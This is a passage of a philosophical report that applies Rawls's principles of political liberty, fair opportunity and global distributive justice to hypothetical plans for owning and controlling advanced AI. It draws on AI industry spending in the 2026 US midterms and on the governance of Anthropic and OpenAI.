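The best-known evidence of unequal influence comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), in which the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002. They used surveys to estimate what people at different incomes wanted, then checked which changes the government adopted. Once they accounted for the views of affluent people and organized interest groups, the views of people with average incomes had almost no effect. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that only one in five affluent people supported, compared with 45% of those that four in five supported.

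Other political scientists drew a less alarming conclusion from the same data. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%, or about 98 wins to 87. Chance could easily produce a gap that size. But proposals that only the poor supported seldom passed.

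The critics are right that the middle class usually gets what it wants, but this may be because the rich want the same thing. Fair value requires a chance to influence the result, and someone who gets her way only when richer people agree with her doesn't have much of one. The poor did badly in both analyses, and Rawls's guarantee applies equally to them.

Later studies of other countries also found unequal influence, though its extent varied. *Not Just Money* (2021), by Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer, found that German governments between 1980 and 2013 tended to follow the opinions of better-off citizens and not those of poor ones. German parties receive public funds, and private donations matter less there than in the United States, so limits on campaign money would probably not be enough to make influence equal. Persson and Sundell compared a larger group of countries in *The Rich Have a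 Slight Edge* (2023) and found a smaller advantage for the rich. None of these studies covers a society in which one actor owns the most important technology.

### What the AI industry spent on the 2026 midterms

AI companies and some of their leaders and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the US midterm elections of November 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The center campaigns for stricter rules on political money. Some of the money went to super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

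Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used official filings to trace the spending of two rival networks. OpenAI's president and some of the company's investors funded Leading the Future. Public First, which wants tighter regulation, received $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Together the networks spent $50.7 million on party primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing a single candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a bill to regulate AI and who lost his primary.

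By the general election, AI had become unpopular and the industry had grown more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Most of the Republicans they backed went on to lose, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores said the money spent on his race had helped draw attention to AI as an issue. This gives Narveson some support, since voters heard the advertisements and often chose someone else.

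But a donor can have influence without winning elections. Sledge describes a method the cryptocurrency industry had already used, building up a huge fund and spending it against candidates who favor unwelcome regulation. Other legislators may then avoid the subject. Leading the Future still had $34 million at its latest report before the election, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's findings. This kind of influence is hard to measure, because nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to write after seeing what happened to Bores.

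The industry could afford to spend far more. In the 2026 midterms, House and Senate candidates spent about $3.2 billion, according to USAFacts' *How much are candidates spending for the 2026 midterm?* (2026), and outside groups spent $3.69 billion, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). The AI industry's $180 million is about 2.6% of the combined $6.9 billion, a total that omits some party spending and the last days of the candidates' campaigns.

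Alphabet, Google's parent company and a leading AI developer, had revenue of just over $400 billion in 2025. One percent of that is $4 billion, or about 58% of all the campaign spending counted here. Most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, so a hypothetical company with $50 billion a year in revenue from AI alone may be a better comparison. One percent of its revenue would be $500 million, or about 7% of campaign spending and ten times what the two AI networks spent on the primaries.

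Concentrated political money comes from individuals as well as AI companies. Semblen found that the 25 largest individual donors gave at least $1.03 billion to outside groups, equal to about 28% of what those groups spent. But if the whole $100,000 consists of transfers, Plan B's controller would pay $6.8 trillion a year to the poorest fifth alone. A thousandth of that would match all campaign spending in 2026.

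### Keeping wealth out of politics

One remedy is to let people become very rich but prevent them from turning their wealth into political power. To do this, Rawls suggests that a government could give parties tax money in proportion to their votes at recent elections, pay for public debate, limit donations and give people more equal access to the media. Some of these measures limit speech, which he accepts provided they don't restrict its content.

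The US Supreme Court took a different view in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). It allowed limits on contributions to candidates but struck down limits on what candidates and independent groups spend. In his lecture on the basic liberties, Rawls objected that the Court came close to treating representation as fair when it matches the influence people actually exert. By that standard, representation would count as fair even if a controller of AI could sway most voters.

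These measures would help most with campaign money. A strict limit on outside spending would have prevented the $21.3 million fight over Bores. It would do little about the influence of an AI assistant that half the country consults before voting, and nothing about a government's dependence on one supplier. Lawmakers could require assistants to present every party's position accurately, but that comes close to controlling the content of speech. Independent audits for political bias would raise fewer problems, if the government couldn't choose the auditors.

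Legislators would also have to pass these laws. Edmundson expects rich people to weaken any barrier between wealth and politics, because they already influence legislators and may gain influence over judges. He points to the Supreme Court's decisions from *Buckley* to *McCutcheon v. Federal Election Commission* (2014), the last of which struck down a limit on the total that one person could give to candidates and parties.

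### Dispersing ownership

Rawls prefers to prevent large concentrations of wealth in the first place. In §41 of *Justice as Fairness*, he compares how five kinds of society would work if they achieved their own aims. He quickly rejects laissez-faire capitalism because it offers only formal equality, and a command economy under a one-party state because it violates the basic liberties.

Rawls's objection to welfare-state capitalism is more relevant to AI. Under this system, the government may pay generous benefits, but a small class can own nearly all the means of production and so control the economy and much of political life. The milder version of Plan B is an extreme case of this, with payments far higher than those of any existing welfare state and one owner instead of a small class. Rawls rejects welfare-state capitalism because it lets a small class have this control, so higher payments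 wouldn't meet his objection.

Rawls thinks two other systems could satisfy his principles. In a property-owning democracy, people may own productive assets privately, but laws on inheritance, education and competition spread assets and skills widely from the start. Under liberal socialism, society owns the means of production, while firms compete in markets and parties compete for votes. He leaves the choice between them to each society.

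Edmundson argues that Rawls should not have left the question of ownership open. Wealth brings political power, which people then use to protect and increase their wealth. Since the fair value of the political liberties belongs to the first principle, the constitution has to secure it, and the people who write the constitution should not risk it. If they leave ownership to the legislature, the decision falls to people who know what they stand to gain. Edmundson concludes that the constitution should place the "commanding heights" of the economy under public ownership, while small businesses could stay private. The data centers and models behind the most advanced AI would probably count as commanding heights, though Edmundson was writing about the economy in general.

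Thomas (2017), in *The Demands of Democratic Ownership*, defends property-owning democracy. He agrees with Edmundson that fair value is essential, but he thinks breaking up large concentrations of capital would protect it without abolishing private ownership. He argues that a society that allows private ownership of productive assets needs safeguards against their concentration, and that once every citizen owns capital, there is no class of capitalists to dominate the rest. Rawls worried that a property-owning democracy might drift back toward concentration, but Thomas replies that this is speculation, since none has ever existed.

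This reply works equally well against Thomas, because nobody has shown that the system would last. *Property-Owning Democracy*, a short history of the idea, warns egalitarians against presenting property-owning democracy as a clear practical alternative to socialism or the welfare state.

For AI, the disagreement depends partly on how many projects can afford to build the most advanced models. If ten companies can, the government can stop any of them from buying the others. If only one project can, breaking it up would leave nobody with the most advanced AI. Thomas's approach could then disperse only the project's shares. That may not disperse control, because, as Furendal notes, managers usually run large companies whatever the shareholders think, and some founders keep special shares with extra votes.

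Suppose citizens own 900 million shares in an AI company with one vote each, while the founder has 100 million shares with ten votes each. The citizens own 90% of the company and receive 90% of its dividends, but the founder has 1 billion of the 1.9 billion votes and can outvote them on every decision. A public fund therefore needs voting power as well as dividends, as in Senator Sanders's proposal.

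### Whether public ownership would be any better

Edmundson also argues for public ownership on the grounds that political influence is hard to measure. Citizens might never agree on whether a company has too much of it, but they can easily check whether the public owns the company. He therefore thinks a constitution should rely on ownership.

Political influence is hard to measure, as the dispute over Gilens and Page's data shows. But ownership is easier to check partly because it is different from influence. The AI in Plan B could belong to the public on paper while one official decided everything without appeal. Rawls also asks only for rough equality, and rough measures are enough to find serious failures. For example, a controller on whom every hospital and army unit depends clearly has more influence than a nurse with the same talent for politics. For closer cases, a society can use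 simple rules that it can enforce without measuring influence, such as a fixed limit on donations or a requirement that no company supply more than half of the government's AI.

Public ownership may also concentrate power in the government. Furendal warns that if the state is not democratic, a small political elite can abuse assets that supposedly belong to everyone. Rawls says in §45 that legislators and parties in a liberal socialist society must be independent of government control and bureaucratic power, just as those in a private-property democracy must be independent of private wealth.

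This is a greater problem for a single AI project than for the socialism Rawls had in mind. He expected power to be spread among competing firms as well as competing parties, but a single project has no competitors. Suppose the governing party used its AI to identify wavering voters, test thousands of messages on them and predict the opposition's plans. It would have an advantage that no private donor has ever had, even though every citizen owned an equal share of the AI.

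Furendal considers several forms of collective ownership short of full nationalization, the most radical of his options. Governments could offer a public AI service alongside private ones, put shares into a democratically controlled fund or give citizens' representatives seats on company boards. He doesn't think the case for collective ownership necessarily requires a society to abandon private ownership, and he finds that case most convincing when private companies become powerful enough to threaten the institutions that protect justice and democracy. The public service seems especially useful for fair value because it would give the government another supplier, reducing dependence on private owners without putting all the most advanced AI under one authority.

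### How the three plans fare

The milder version of Plan B fails, like the original. Even if the controller stayed out of election campaigns and gave every party the same access to his AI, the government would depend on systems that only he could provide. He might never use the influence this gave him, but legislators would have to plan in case he did.

Plan A has some advantages because several developers compete. The government can change suppliers, and rivals may back opposite sides of a political dispute, as Leading the Future and Public First did over regulation. Voters can learn something from such disputes. But Rawls observes in §36 that the better-off gain the most influence over matters on which they normally agree. Developers who disagree about safety rules might all oppose a heavy tax on AI profits, and their competition would then protect voters much less. Plan A also relies on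 ordinary law, and current American law lets a few donors spend as much as they like on politics. Under law of that kind, Plan A would probably not give citizens a fair chance of political influence.

Under Plan C, no private owner can use the profits from the most advanced AI to dominate politics. The plan's passing depends on whether the public can really remove the project's heads. If the project runs the electoral rolls, supplies the assistant that most voters consult and decides what the opposition may know about its work, its heads might survive every election without breaking a law. Separate election systems, independent inspectors and publicly funded opposition parties would give the public a realistic chance of removing them.

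All three plans may therefore fail as they stand. Plan B's payments would still not be a reason to reconsider it, because voters under Plans A and C can demand better laws, while the public under Plan B cannot make the controller give up his position. If a second AI supplier and better-funded elections reduced the income of the poorest fifth under Plan C from $85,000 to $80,000, Rawls's ranking would still require these reforms, because fair value comes before income.

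## Who can get the positions that control advanced AI

Many of the people who decide how AI behaves work for companies and never run for public office. Fair equality of opportunity, the next requirement in Rawls's order, covers their positions too. Because it ranks above the difference principle, it could rule out Plan B even if the plan leaves citizens enough political influence.

### Open in law and open in practice

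In §12 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls starts with a weaker rule, "careers open to talents", which gives everyone the same legal right to compete for a position. In an essay that Rawls cites, the philosopher Bernard Williams showed how little this right can achieve. He imagined a society that had always recruited its warriors from rich families. Reformers open the places to anyone who passes a test of strength, but the rich still win nearly all of them because everyone else is underfed. Fair equality of opportunity would require the society to address the hunger.

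In §13 of *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls says that a constitution should guarantee careers open to talents, but he leaves fair equality of opportunity to legislators because it is much harder to tell whether a society has achieved it. A constitution could therefore forbid anyone to reserve the controller's position for one family and leave schools and inheritance to ordinary laws. Rawls compares such laws to the draft in professional basketball, where the weakest teams choose new players first to keep the winners of one fair season from dominating all the later ones.

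Rawls also describes a "natural aristocracy", in which positions are legally open, nobody tries to offset the effects of class, and the gifted may have only advantages that help the poor. He notes that an ideal feudal system might try to satisfy the difference principle. Plan B resembles that feudal system, with a controller in place of the lord.

### Why people can object to a profitable exclusion

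Rawls accepts in §14 that keeping some groups out of certain positions might make everyone better off, including the people kept out. Fair equality of opportunity still forbids excluding them. They would lose more than income, because they could not develop themselves through the "skillful and devoted exercise of social duties", which he calls "one of the main forms of human good".

Suppose an engineer under Plan B would be excellent at deciding which AI systems are safe to release, but the controller gives such jobs only to his friends. She receives her $100,000 and may enjoy her life, but raising her income to $200,000 would not answer her complaint that she is excluded from these jobs.

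In §46, Rawls makes one exception, allowing unequal opportunity if it increases the opportunities of those who have less. He mentions Edmund Burke's view that great ruling families benefit the whole society, and replies that a general benefit is not enough. Burke would have to show that removing the families' privileges would leave disadvantaged people with even fewer opportunities. A controller might say that his AI tutors help millions of poor children become doctors. But the project in Plan C could provide the same tutors, so he would have to explain why the tutors depend on keeping his position closed to others.

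### Who fills the seats at Anthropic and OpenAI

At an AI company, founders with enough votes can choose the directors, the directors choose the chief executive, and the chief executive's staff decide what behavior to train into the models. Public regulators can set limits on all of them.

Anthropic's most unusual governing body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats. The trust generally elects and removes a majority of the company's directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year of searching and interviews. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect later trustees, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

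*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the board had seven seats before the listing. The trust filled four (one was vacant), common shareholders filled two, and investors with preferred shares filled one. The listing would give a company owned by seven co-founders one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if most of the seven cannot agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. Any four co-founders who agree could therefore decide these elections.

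The co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, but Lichtenberg notes that they could give away 98% and still keep their say over the controlling vote. Plan B separates sharing wealth from sharing power in the same way, on a larger scale. The special share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven co-founders remaining in the founders' company. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms after most of the founders have gone, so shareholders will not be able to replace all the directors they elect in a single year. The trust's own share does not expire.

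OpenAI has a nonprofit that oversees the company. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the nonprofit's board alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them, as long as it holds a special class of stock. The nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*, so to some extent they oversee themselves.

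| Position | Who fills it | Who can remove the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic trustee | The trustees | The trustees, by not re-electing the holder |
| Most Anthropic directors | The trust | The trust |
| Other Anthropic directors after the listing | Shareholders, with 50.1% of votes in the founders' share | Mainly the same voters |
| OpenAI company director | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board |
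| Chief executive of either company | The company's board | The company's board |
| Staff who shape the models | Managers | Managers |
| Head of a US federal agency | Usually the president, with the Senate's consent | Usually the president, within legal limits |

Formal powers to remove leaders don't always work. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their own seats. The staff had more power than their formal positions suggested, though they used it to restore Altman.

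### Scarce seats and closed seats

Only one person can be US president at a time, but that scarcity alone doesn't violate fair equality of opportunity. A position is closed if people outside a particular group cannot get it, however able they are. It is self-perpetuating if the people who hold it, or their colleagues, choose who holds it next.

The founders' votes at Anthropic are almost closed to newcomers, because they are reserved for people who helped start the company in 2021. Even some of those people were left out. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic still considers a co-founder, is not among the seven members of the founders' company, as Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*. The filing calls the seven the "initial" members, so others may be able to join, but a talented outsider cannot simply apply.

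Founders could reply that a bakery owner doesn't advertise for a replacement either. This reply is reasonable when a rival can open another bakery, but it is weaker when starting a rival costs many billions of dollars, and it fails under Plan B, where there is only one controller. A baker's authority is also different, because a baker's decisions have little effect on people who buy their bread elsewhere.

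The trustees of Anthropic's trust choose their own successors, but the trust is not obviously closed to outsiders. When it appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, Anthropic (2026) said that trustees are chosen for their expertise and hold no equity in the company. Of the other three trustees in October, one ran a global health organization, one ran a national security think tank, and one taught physics at Harvard. Nobody buys a seat, and ability clearly counts, but an equally able person unknown to the trustees has no evident way to compete. The rules could be fairer than they look, since the trust agreement was not public when loops examined the company's structure in early October.

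The same people can also get positions at competing companies. Paul Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. He also joined its safety committee, which makes the final decision on releasing new models. This single case is weak evidence that such positions are open only to a closed circle. Both companies may simply have chosen Christiano for his ability, since he helped to develop one of the main methods for training language models.

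Giving ordinary shareholders more votes would do little for fair opportunity, because rich investors would gain most of the influence. A Reuters article published by KSL put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion, so 1% of the company would cost about $15 billion. Anthropic defends its founders' votes by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Insulation from investors may well protect that mission, but it is not a reason for the seven founders in particular to keep the votes, since an open competition could also find good stewards.

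A position can be open to everyone and still give its holder unjust power. If Plan B chose a new controller every ten years by a fair examination, it would do much better on fair equality of opportunity, but nobody could appeal the controller's decisions.

### Whether class or nationality decides

The small number of seats makes unfairness hard to detect. Suppose talent and motivation are spread evenly across classes, and a perfectly fair process fills the five seats on a trust. The chance that nobody from the poorest fifth of families gets one is

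0.8^5 ≈ 33%.

Finding no such person on one trust would therefore show very little. With 40 seats across several companies, the chance of finding none falls to about 0.01%, so an absence would need an explanation.

The earlier steps toward these positions are easier to study. *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (2023), by Raj Chetty, David Deming and John Friedman, found that American students from the richest 1% of families were more than twice as likely as middle-class students with the same test scores to attend one of 12 highly selective private colleges. To the extent that AI companies recruit from those colleges, class influences who gets the jobs even if every interviewer is fair. The comparison probably understates the influence of class, because family income also affects test scores.

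Nationality does not seem to be a formal bar to joining company boards. Chris Liddell, an Anthropic director, comes from New Zealand. In July 2026, OpenAI named David Vélez, the Colombian chief executive of the bank Nubank, to its boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). But both men already had very successful international careers, which a talented teenager in a poor country has far less chance of starting. Public regulators are more restrictive, since most US federal civil service jobs are open only to citizens.

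### Whether opportunity should come before income

Richard Arneson argues in *Against Rawlsian Equality of Opportunity* (1999) that ranking fair opportunity above income, as Rawls does, favors talented people over those who are worse off. A poor person with little marketable talent gains nothing from a fair contest she was never going to win. If a society has to choose between making that contest fairer and raising her income, Rawls's principles require it to make the contest fairer.

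The three plans make this objection look especially strong. Choosing Plan C over Plan B costs the poorest fifth of a country of 340 million people about $1 trillion a year. If the only benefit were fair competition for 100 controlling positions, the poor would be paying about $10 billion a year for each position, and almost none of them would ever hold one.

Rawls's own premises support Arneson here. In §12, he says natural talent is as morally arbitrary as social class. It is then unclear why equality between equally talented people should matter more than the prospects of those with the least talent. Rawls also concedes that no society can fully achieve fair opportunity while families exist, since parents influence their children's abilities and ambitions. If the principle required perfect equality of opportunity, society would never get to considering incomes, so he needs it to require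 only rough equality.

Robert Taylor's *Self-Realization and the Priority of Fair Equality of Opportunity* (2004) defends that priority. He draws on Rawls's view that people generally enjoy using their developed abilities, and enjoy it more as the activity becomes more complex. Many people develop these abilities through work, and Taylor connects this interest in self-realization to autonomy, so more income cannot simply replace it. His argument also applies to jobs below the top, since a would-be electrician loses a chance at self-realization if only electricians' children can get training.

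In *Race, Labor, and the Fair Equality of Opportunity Principle* (2004), Seana Shiffrin defends the principle by appealing to the importance of work in people's lives. Most adults have to work, and their jobs take up much of their time and affect how others treat them. Unfair access to jobs therefore does harm that more money may not repair.

Both defenses explain why opportunity matters a great deal, but neither clearly shows that it should outweigh every possible gain for the poor. In a note to §50 of *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls says that a weaker priority, or a weaker principle of opportunity, might be better, and that he does not know which is best. Fair opportunity is therefore a less secure basis for rejecting Plan B than the basic liberties are.

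### If AI does most of the skilled work

Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity governs how people's chances compare and sets no minimum number of good jobs. Suppose one worker in five now has a job with real responsibility, and AI reduces this to one in 1,000. If rich and poor people of equal talent still have equal chances of getting those jobs, society satisfies the principle as well as before.

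Such a change would strengthen Arneson's objection. Fair access to skilled jobs helps people with many kinds and levels of talent when there are millions of these jobs, but it mostly helps the exceptionally talented when only one worker in 1,000 has one. Taylor's argument would also apply to fewer people, since almost everyone would have to develop their abilities outside paid work, perhaps in music, sports or local clubs.

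On the other hand, the remaining positions would carry more power, so favoritism in filling them would do more damage. That damage would fall on everyone the holders govern, including people who never wanted the job. The best reason for opening the positions might then come from political liberty, with self-realization as a secondary reason. A society could also create responsible roles that efficiency doesn't require, such as places on local panels that review decisions made by AI. (How to value the powers of office alongside income is a further question under the difference principle.)

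### Elections, competitions and lots

Elections would let the public remove the people in the top positions, and neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's nonprofit allows this. But candidates need money and publicity, so elections can favor the rich unless society limits these advantages. Voters are also poorly placed to choose the engineer who tests a model for dangerous abilities.

Open competition suits technical jobs better. A project could advertise every post, publish its selection criteria and hide applicants' names and colleges during the first round. This would help unknown engineers, but not people whose schools never taught them enough mathematics to apply. Someone independent should set the criteria, because current leaders could define talent as similarity to themselves.

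Selection by lot removes favoritism from the final choice but not unfairness from the earlier stages. If 50 of 1,000 qualified applicants come from the poorest fifth of families, a lottery among them gives that fifth only 5% of the places on average. Drawing from all adults would raise its share to about 20%, but many of the winners would lack technical knowledge. Ancient Athens dealt with a similar problem by filling most offices by lot and electing its generals.

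AI could make it more practical to choose panel members by lot, because it could explain technical questions to people without training. The explanations would have to come from systems that the project's leaders did not control, since otherwise the leaders could steer the panel that was supposed to check them.

Plan C could combine these methods, with elected officials appointing and removing the project's heads, open competition for technical staff, and a panel of citizens chosen by lot to review appointments. Plan B could use open competition for every position below the controller's, which would be a real improvement for the engineer who wanted to work on safety. But the controller's own position would remain closed, and he could end the competition whenever he liked.

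## Whose position counts when one actor controls AI for all humanity

This report has so far defined the least advantaged as the poorest fifth of one country, but the most advanced AI would affect people everywhere. To apply the difference principle, someone must first decide which population's worst-off group counts, and that decision can change which plan ranks first.

Suppose Plans B and C have these effects in the home country, where the AI is based, and in the world as a whole:

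| Invented plan | Yearly income per person, home country's poorest fifth | Yearly income per person, world's poorest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| B | $100,000 | $3,000 |
| C | $85,000 | $8,000 |

If only the home country counts, the minimum is $100,000 under Plan B and $85,000 under Plan C, so the difference principle ranks Plan B first. If everyone counts, the minimum is $3,000 under Plan B and $8,000 under Plan C, so it ranks Plan C first. The $15,000 that poor people in the home country would lose under Plan C then doesn't affect the ranking, because they are far from the worst off.

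Counting everyone doesn't always favor Plan C. Plan B would win both comparisons if its controller paid the world's poorest $9,000. But the choice of population also affects the tests that come before income, because it determines who must have equal political liberty. Under Plan C, only the home country's public can remove the project's heads. A farmer in Malawi couldn't remove them, just as she couldn't remove the controller under Plan B.

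Most American proposals for sharing AI wealth would share it only with Americans. Senator Sanders's fund might pay each American a dividend of a little over $1,000 a year. If the fund divided the same total among the world's 8.2 billion people, each would get about $43 a year.

### Why Rawls kept the difference principle at home

Rawls developed his two principles for an imagined closed society, which people enter by birth and leave by death. He addressed foreign relations at length in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), where the representatives behind the veil of ignorance act for peoples instead of individuals. They agree to respect one another's independence, keep treaties, honor human rights and help societies that cannot establish decent institutions on their own, but they do not adopt a worldwide difference principle.

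Rawls calls the societies that need help "burdened". As Huseby explains, these societies are unable, rather than unwilling, to meet the standards that other peoples accept. In §15, Rawls says that richer peoples' duty to assist such a society ends once it can run its own affairs reasonably well, even if it remains much poorer than they are. In the invented example, the duty depends on whether $3,000 a year is too little to support decent institutions. If it is enough, Rawls's duty doesn't require the home country to send anything, although its own poorest citizens have about 33 times as much under Plan B.

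In §16, Rawls defends the end point by imagining two countries that start equally rich. One industrializes and saves. The other prefers a slower, more leisurely life, and some decades later it is half as rich as the first. A worldwide principle with no end point would keep taxing the industrious country to benefit the leisurely one, and Rawls finds this unacceptable because both peoples chose freely. He also thinks a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture. Japan, for example, became rich with few natural resources, while Argentina struggled despite having many.

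This example doesn't fit Plan B well. Most countries never had a realistic chance to build the most advanced AI, and once one actor has sole control, none of the others can. The controller could also keep affecting their wealth, for example by deciding what they pay for AI and which of their industries may use it. Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, makes a similar point about the world before advanced AI, arguing that international conditions help shape the domestic culture that Rawls considers decisive.

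Rawls had another reason to think in terms of separate peoples. Following Immanuel Kant, he expected a world government to be either a global despotism or "a fragile empire torn by frequent civil strife". AI might make such an empire much less fragile. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) consider how to prevent catastrophic failures of global coordination after AI far surpasses human abilities. They mention the option of favoring development paths that give some actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilize the world. An actor with that much power could probably suppress any revolt, so the remaining danger is despotism.

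For a follower of Rawls, this is a strong reason not to create a worldwide controller. But it does not justify ignoring foreigners once the controller has power over them, because Rawls left distribution to each people on the assumption that each people governs itself.

### The cosmopolitan case

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* traces the modern debate largely to the publication of *A Theory of Justice* in 1971. Some of Rawls's readers soon argued that he should have applied his principles to the whole world, a view philosophers call cosmopolitanism.

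In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Charles Beitz gave two arguments for applying Rawls's reasoning globally. The first applies even if countries don't interact. Nobody deserves to be born in a country rich in oil, so representatives who did not know which country they came from would insist on sharing the benefits of natural resources. The second is that if trade and investment already connect the world's economies, the reasons for applying the difference principle within a country also apply across borders. In *Realizing Rawls* (1989), Thomas Pogge argued that nationality is as arbitrary as race or class, so the veil of ignorance should hide it too. A representative who might turn out to be anyone on Earth would worry about the $3,000 position before the $85,000 one.

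Beitz later gave up the idea that claims of justice depend on existing economic ties. According to Abizadeh, he worried that this condition would arbitrarily favor the status quo, and concluded that only feasibility limits the reach of justice. The same worry applies to a sole controller of AI. If poor countries had claims only while they traded with the controller, the controller could end those claims by refusing to trade.

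In Nagel (2015), *El problema de la justicia global*, the Spanish translation of a 2005 article, the philosopher Thomas Nagel accepts that birthplace is arbitrary, as is membership in a state, which most people never chose. He does not think a worldwide difference principle follows, because he reads Rawls as objecting to arbitrary inequalities only when the members of a society jointly impose them on one another. Pogge's comparison with race and class therefore does not settle the matter. Cosmopolitans must also show that the relation that gives fellow citizens claims on one another exists across borders, or that no such relation is necessary.

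### What could give everyone a claim to a share

Abizadeh finds three accounts of this relation in the literature on Rawls's basic structure. One bases claims of distributive justice on people's cooperation, another on the effects of institutions on their lives, and the third on coercion. He argues that justice is already global on all three accounts.

Rawls describes society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage, and some of his followers conclude that people who share no political institutions have no claims to a fair share. Abizadeh replies that this confuses the institutions that justice applies to with the people who have claims. Rawls argues that institutions are needed to keep people's dealings with one another fair, so if people already deal with one another without fair institutions, that is a reason to create them. Otherwise, as an example of Beitz's suggests, slaves could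 not complain of injustice, because their forced labor is not cooperation on fair terms.

The most advanced AI models learn from text that people wrote in many countries, and workers abroad may mine the metals for the controller's chips or label his data. On Abizadeh's reading, all of them can demand fair terms. This account is weak because AI could make most of these people unnecessary. Robert Goodin has objected that a theory of mutual advantage leaves out people who cannot contribute, such as those with severe disabilities. After enough automation, most of humanity might be in that position, including the poorest fifth at home. Cooperation is therefore an unreliable basis for claims against the controller, for citizens of his own country as much as for foreigners.

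AI would affect people who never deal with its controller. Suppose a country earns a third of its export income from call centers, and the controller's AI replaces them within two years. A call center worker there loses her job even if she has never used the AI. Rawls says that the basic structure is the first subject of justice because its effects are "so profound and pervasive, and present from birth". If effects are what matter, it is hard to see why effects on people in other countries shouldn't count.

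This account seems to cover a sole controller easily, but it may cover too much. A country's immigration laws can change a foreigner's whole life, but Nagel denies that she can therefore demand equal consideration from that country. The call center worker might be owed compensation for a harm, or help finding other work, without being owed the same share as a citizen, and the effects on her alone don't determine which of these she is owed.

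Michael Blake's *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy* (2001) gives a narrower account. Legal systems force people to obey, which conflicts with their autonomy, but people also need settled laws to plan their lives. Blake argues that a state can justify this coercion to each citizen only if it cares how much she has compared with her fellow citizens. It owes no such concern to foreigners, because it doesn't coerce them in the same way. According to *Is Coercion a Ground of Distributive Justice?*, which disputes the theory, by coercion Blake means threats that public authorities make against individuals to enforce a whole legal system, including criminal and property law.

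Whether a controller coerces foreigners in this sense depends on what he does abroad:

| What the controller does abroad | Whether it resembles the coercion of a state |
|---|---|
| Sells access to AI and sometimes withdraws it | No, although the effects may be severe |
| Forbids anyone to train a rival model and enforces the ban by force | Partly, since the ban covers one activity |
| Runs the courts, the police and the property registers | Yes |

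The best security argument for exclusive control depends on the middle row. To stop reckless developers in other countries, the controller would have to inspect data centers everywhere and shut some of them down. Blake could reply that a ban on one activity falls well short of a legal system. Abizadeh's argument about borders answers this reply. He argues that states use force to keep foreigners out, which greatly affects what those foreigners can earn, so states cannot claim that they coerce only their own citizens. A worldwide ban on rival AI would similarly determine who could own the most productive technology in the world. A defender who relies on the security argument therefore has trouble denying that the controller owes foreigners a justification for how it shares the proceeds.

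### A ruler who claims no authority

Nagel adds a condition that Blake does not. On his view, citizens owe one another distributive justice because they are subject to coercive laws and also, at least supposedly, make those laws. The state demands their support and acts in their name, so they can ask why they should accept the inequalities it creates. Nagel thinks international bodies such as the World Trade Organization do not meet this condition because they deal with governments and leave enforcement to them.

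A controller who gave laws to the whole world and enforced them directly would supply what Nagel found missing. In a comment on *Nagel's Atlas* (2005), Harry's blog post about a reply to Nagel, the philosopher Chris Bertram objected that on Nagel's view, global justice would begin on the first morning of a global state and not apply the day before, which he thought was silly. Under Plan B, Nagel's view would also give the controller a reason to stop just short of ruling openly.

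The post discussed a reply by A. J. Julius, also titled *Nagel's Atlas*. Abizadeh draws on it for a sharper objection. If justice applies only when a ruler claims to act in his subjects' name, a tyrant can escape it by ruling through force without making that claim, and his rule would be less unjust the closer it came to slavery. *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), a set of notes from a class at Pomona College, raises a similar worry about whether Nagel's argument weakens the case for equality under authoritarian governments.

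Nagel anticipated part of this in a note about colonial rule. He thinks that a colonial government in a broad sense governs in its subjects' name, because it expects them to support its laws and claims that the laws serve their interests. A defender can add that almost every tyrant has told his subjects that they had a duty to obey, and needed them to believe it because he did not have enough soldiers to force everyone.

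AI could remove that need. Suppose the controller never issues a law or asks for anyone's loyalty. His systems cut off a town's electricity when they detect a forbidden data center there, and drones disperse the people who protest. Nagel would still condemn much of this, since he holds that everyone has rights against violence and coercion, whatever institutions they share. But under his view, the townspeople could not object as a matter of justice to receiving $3,000 while others receive $100,000.

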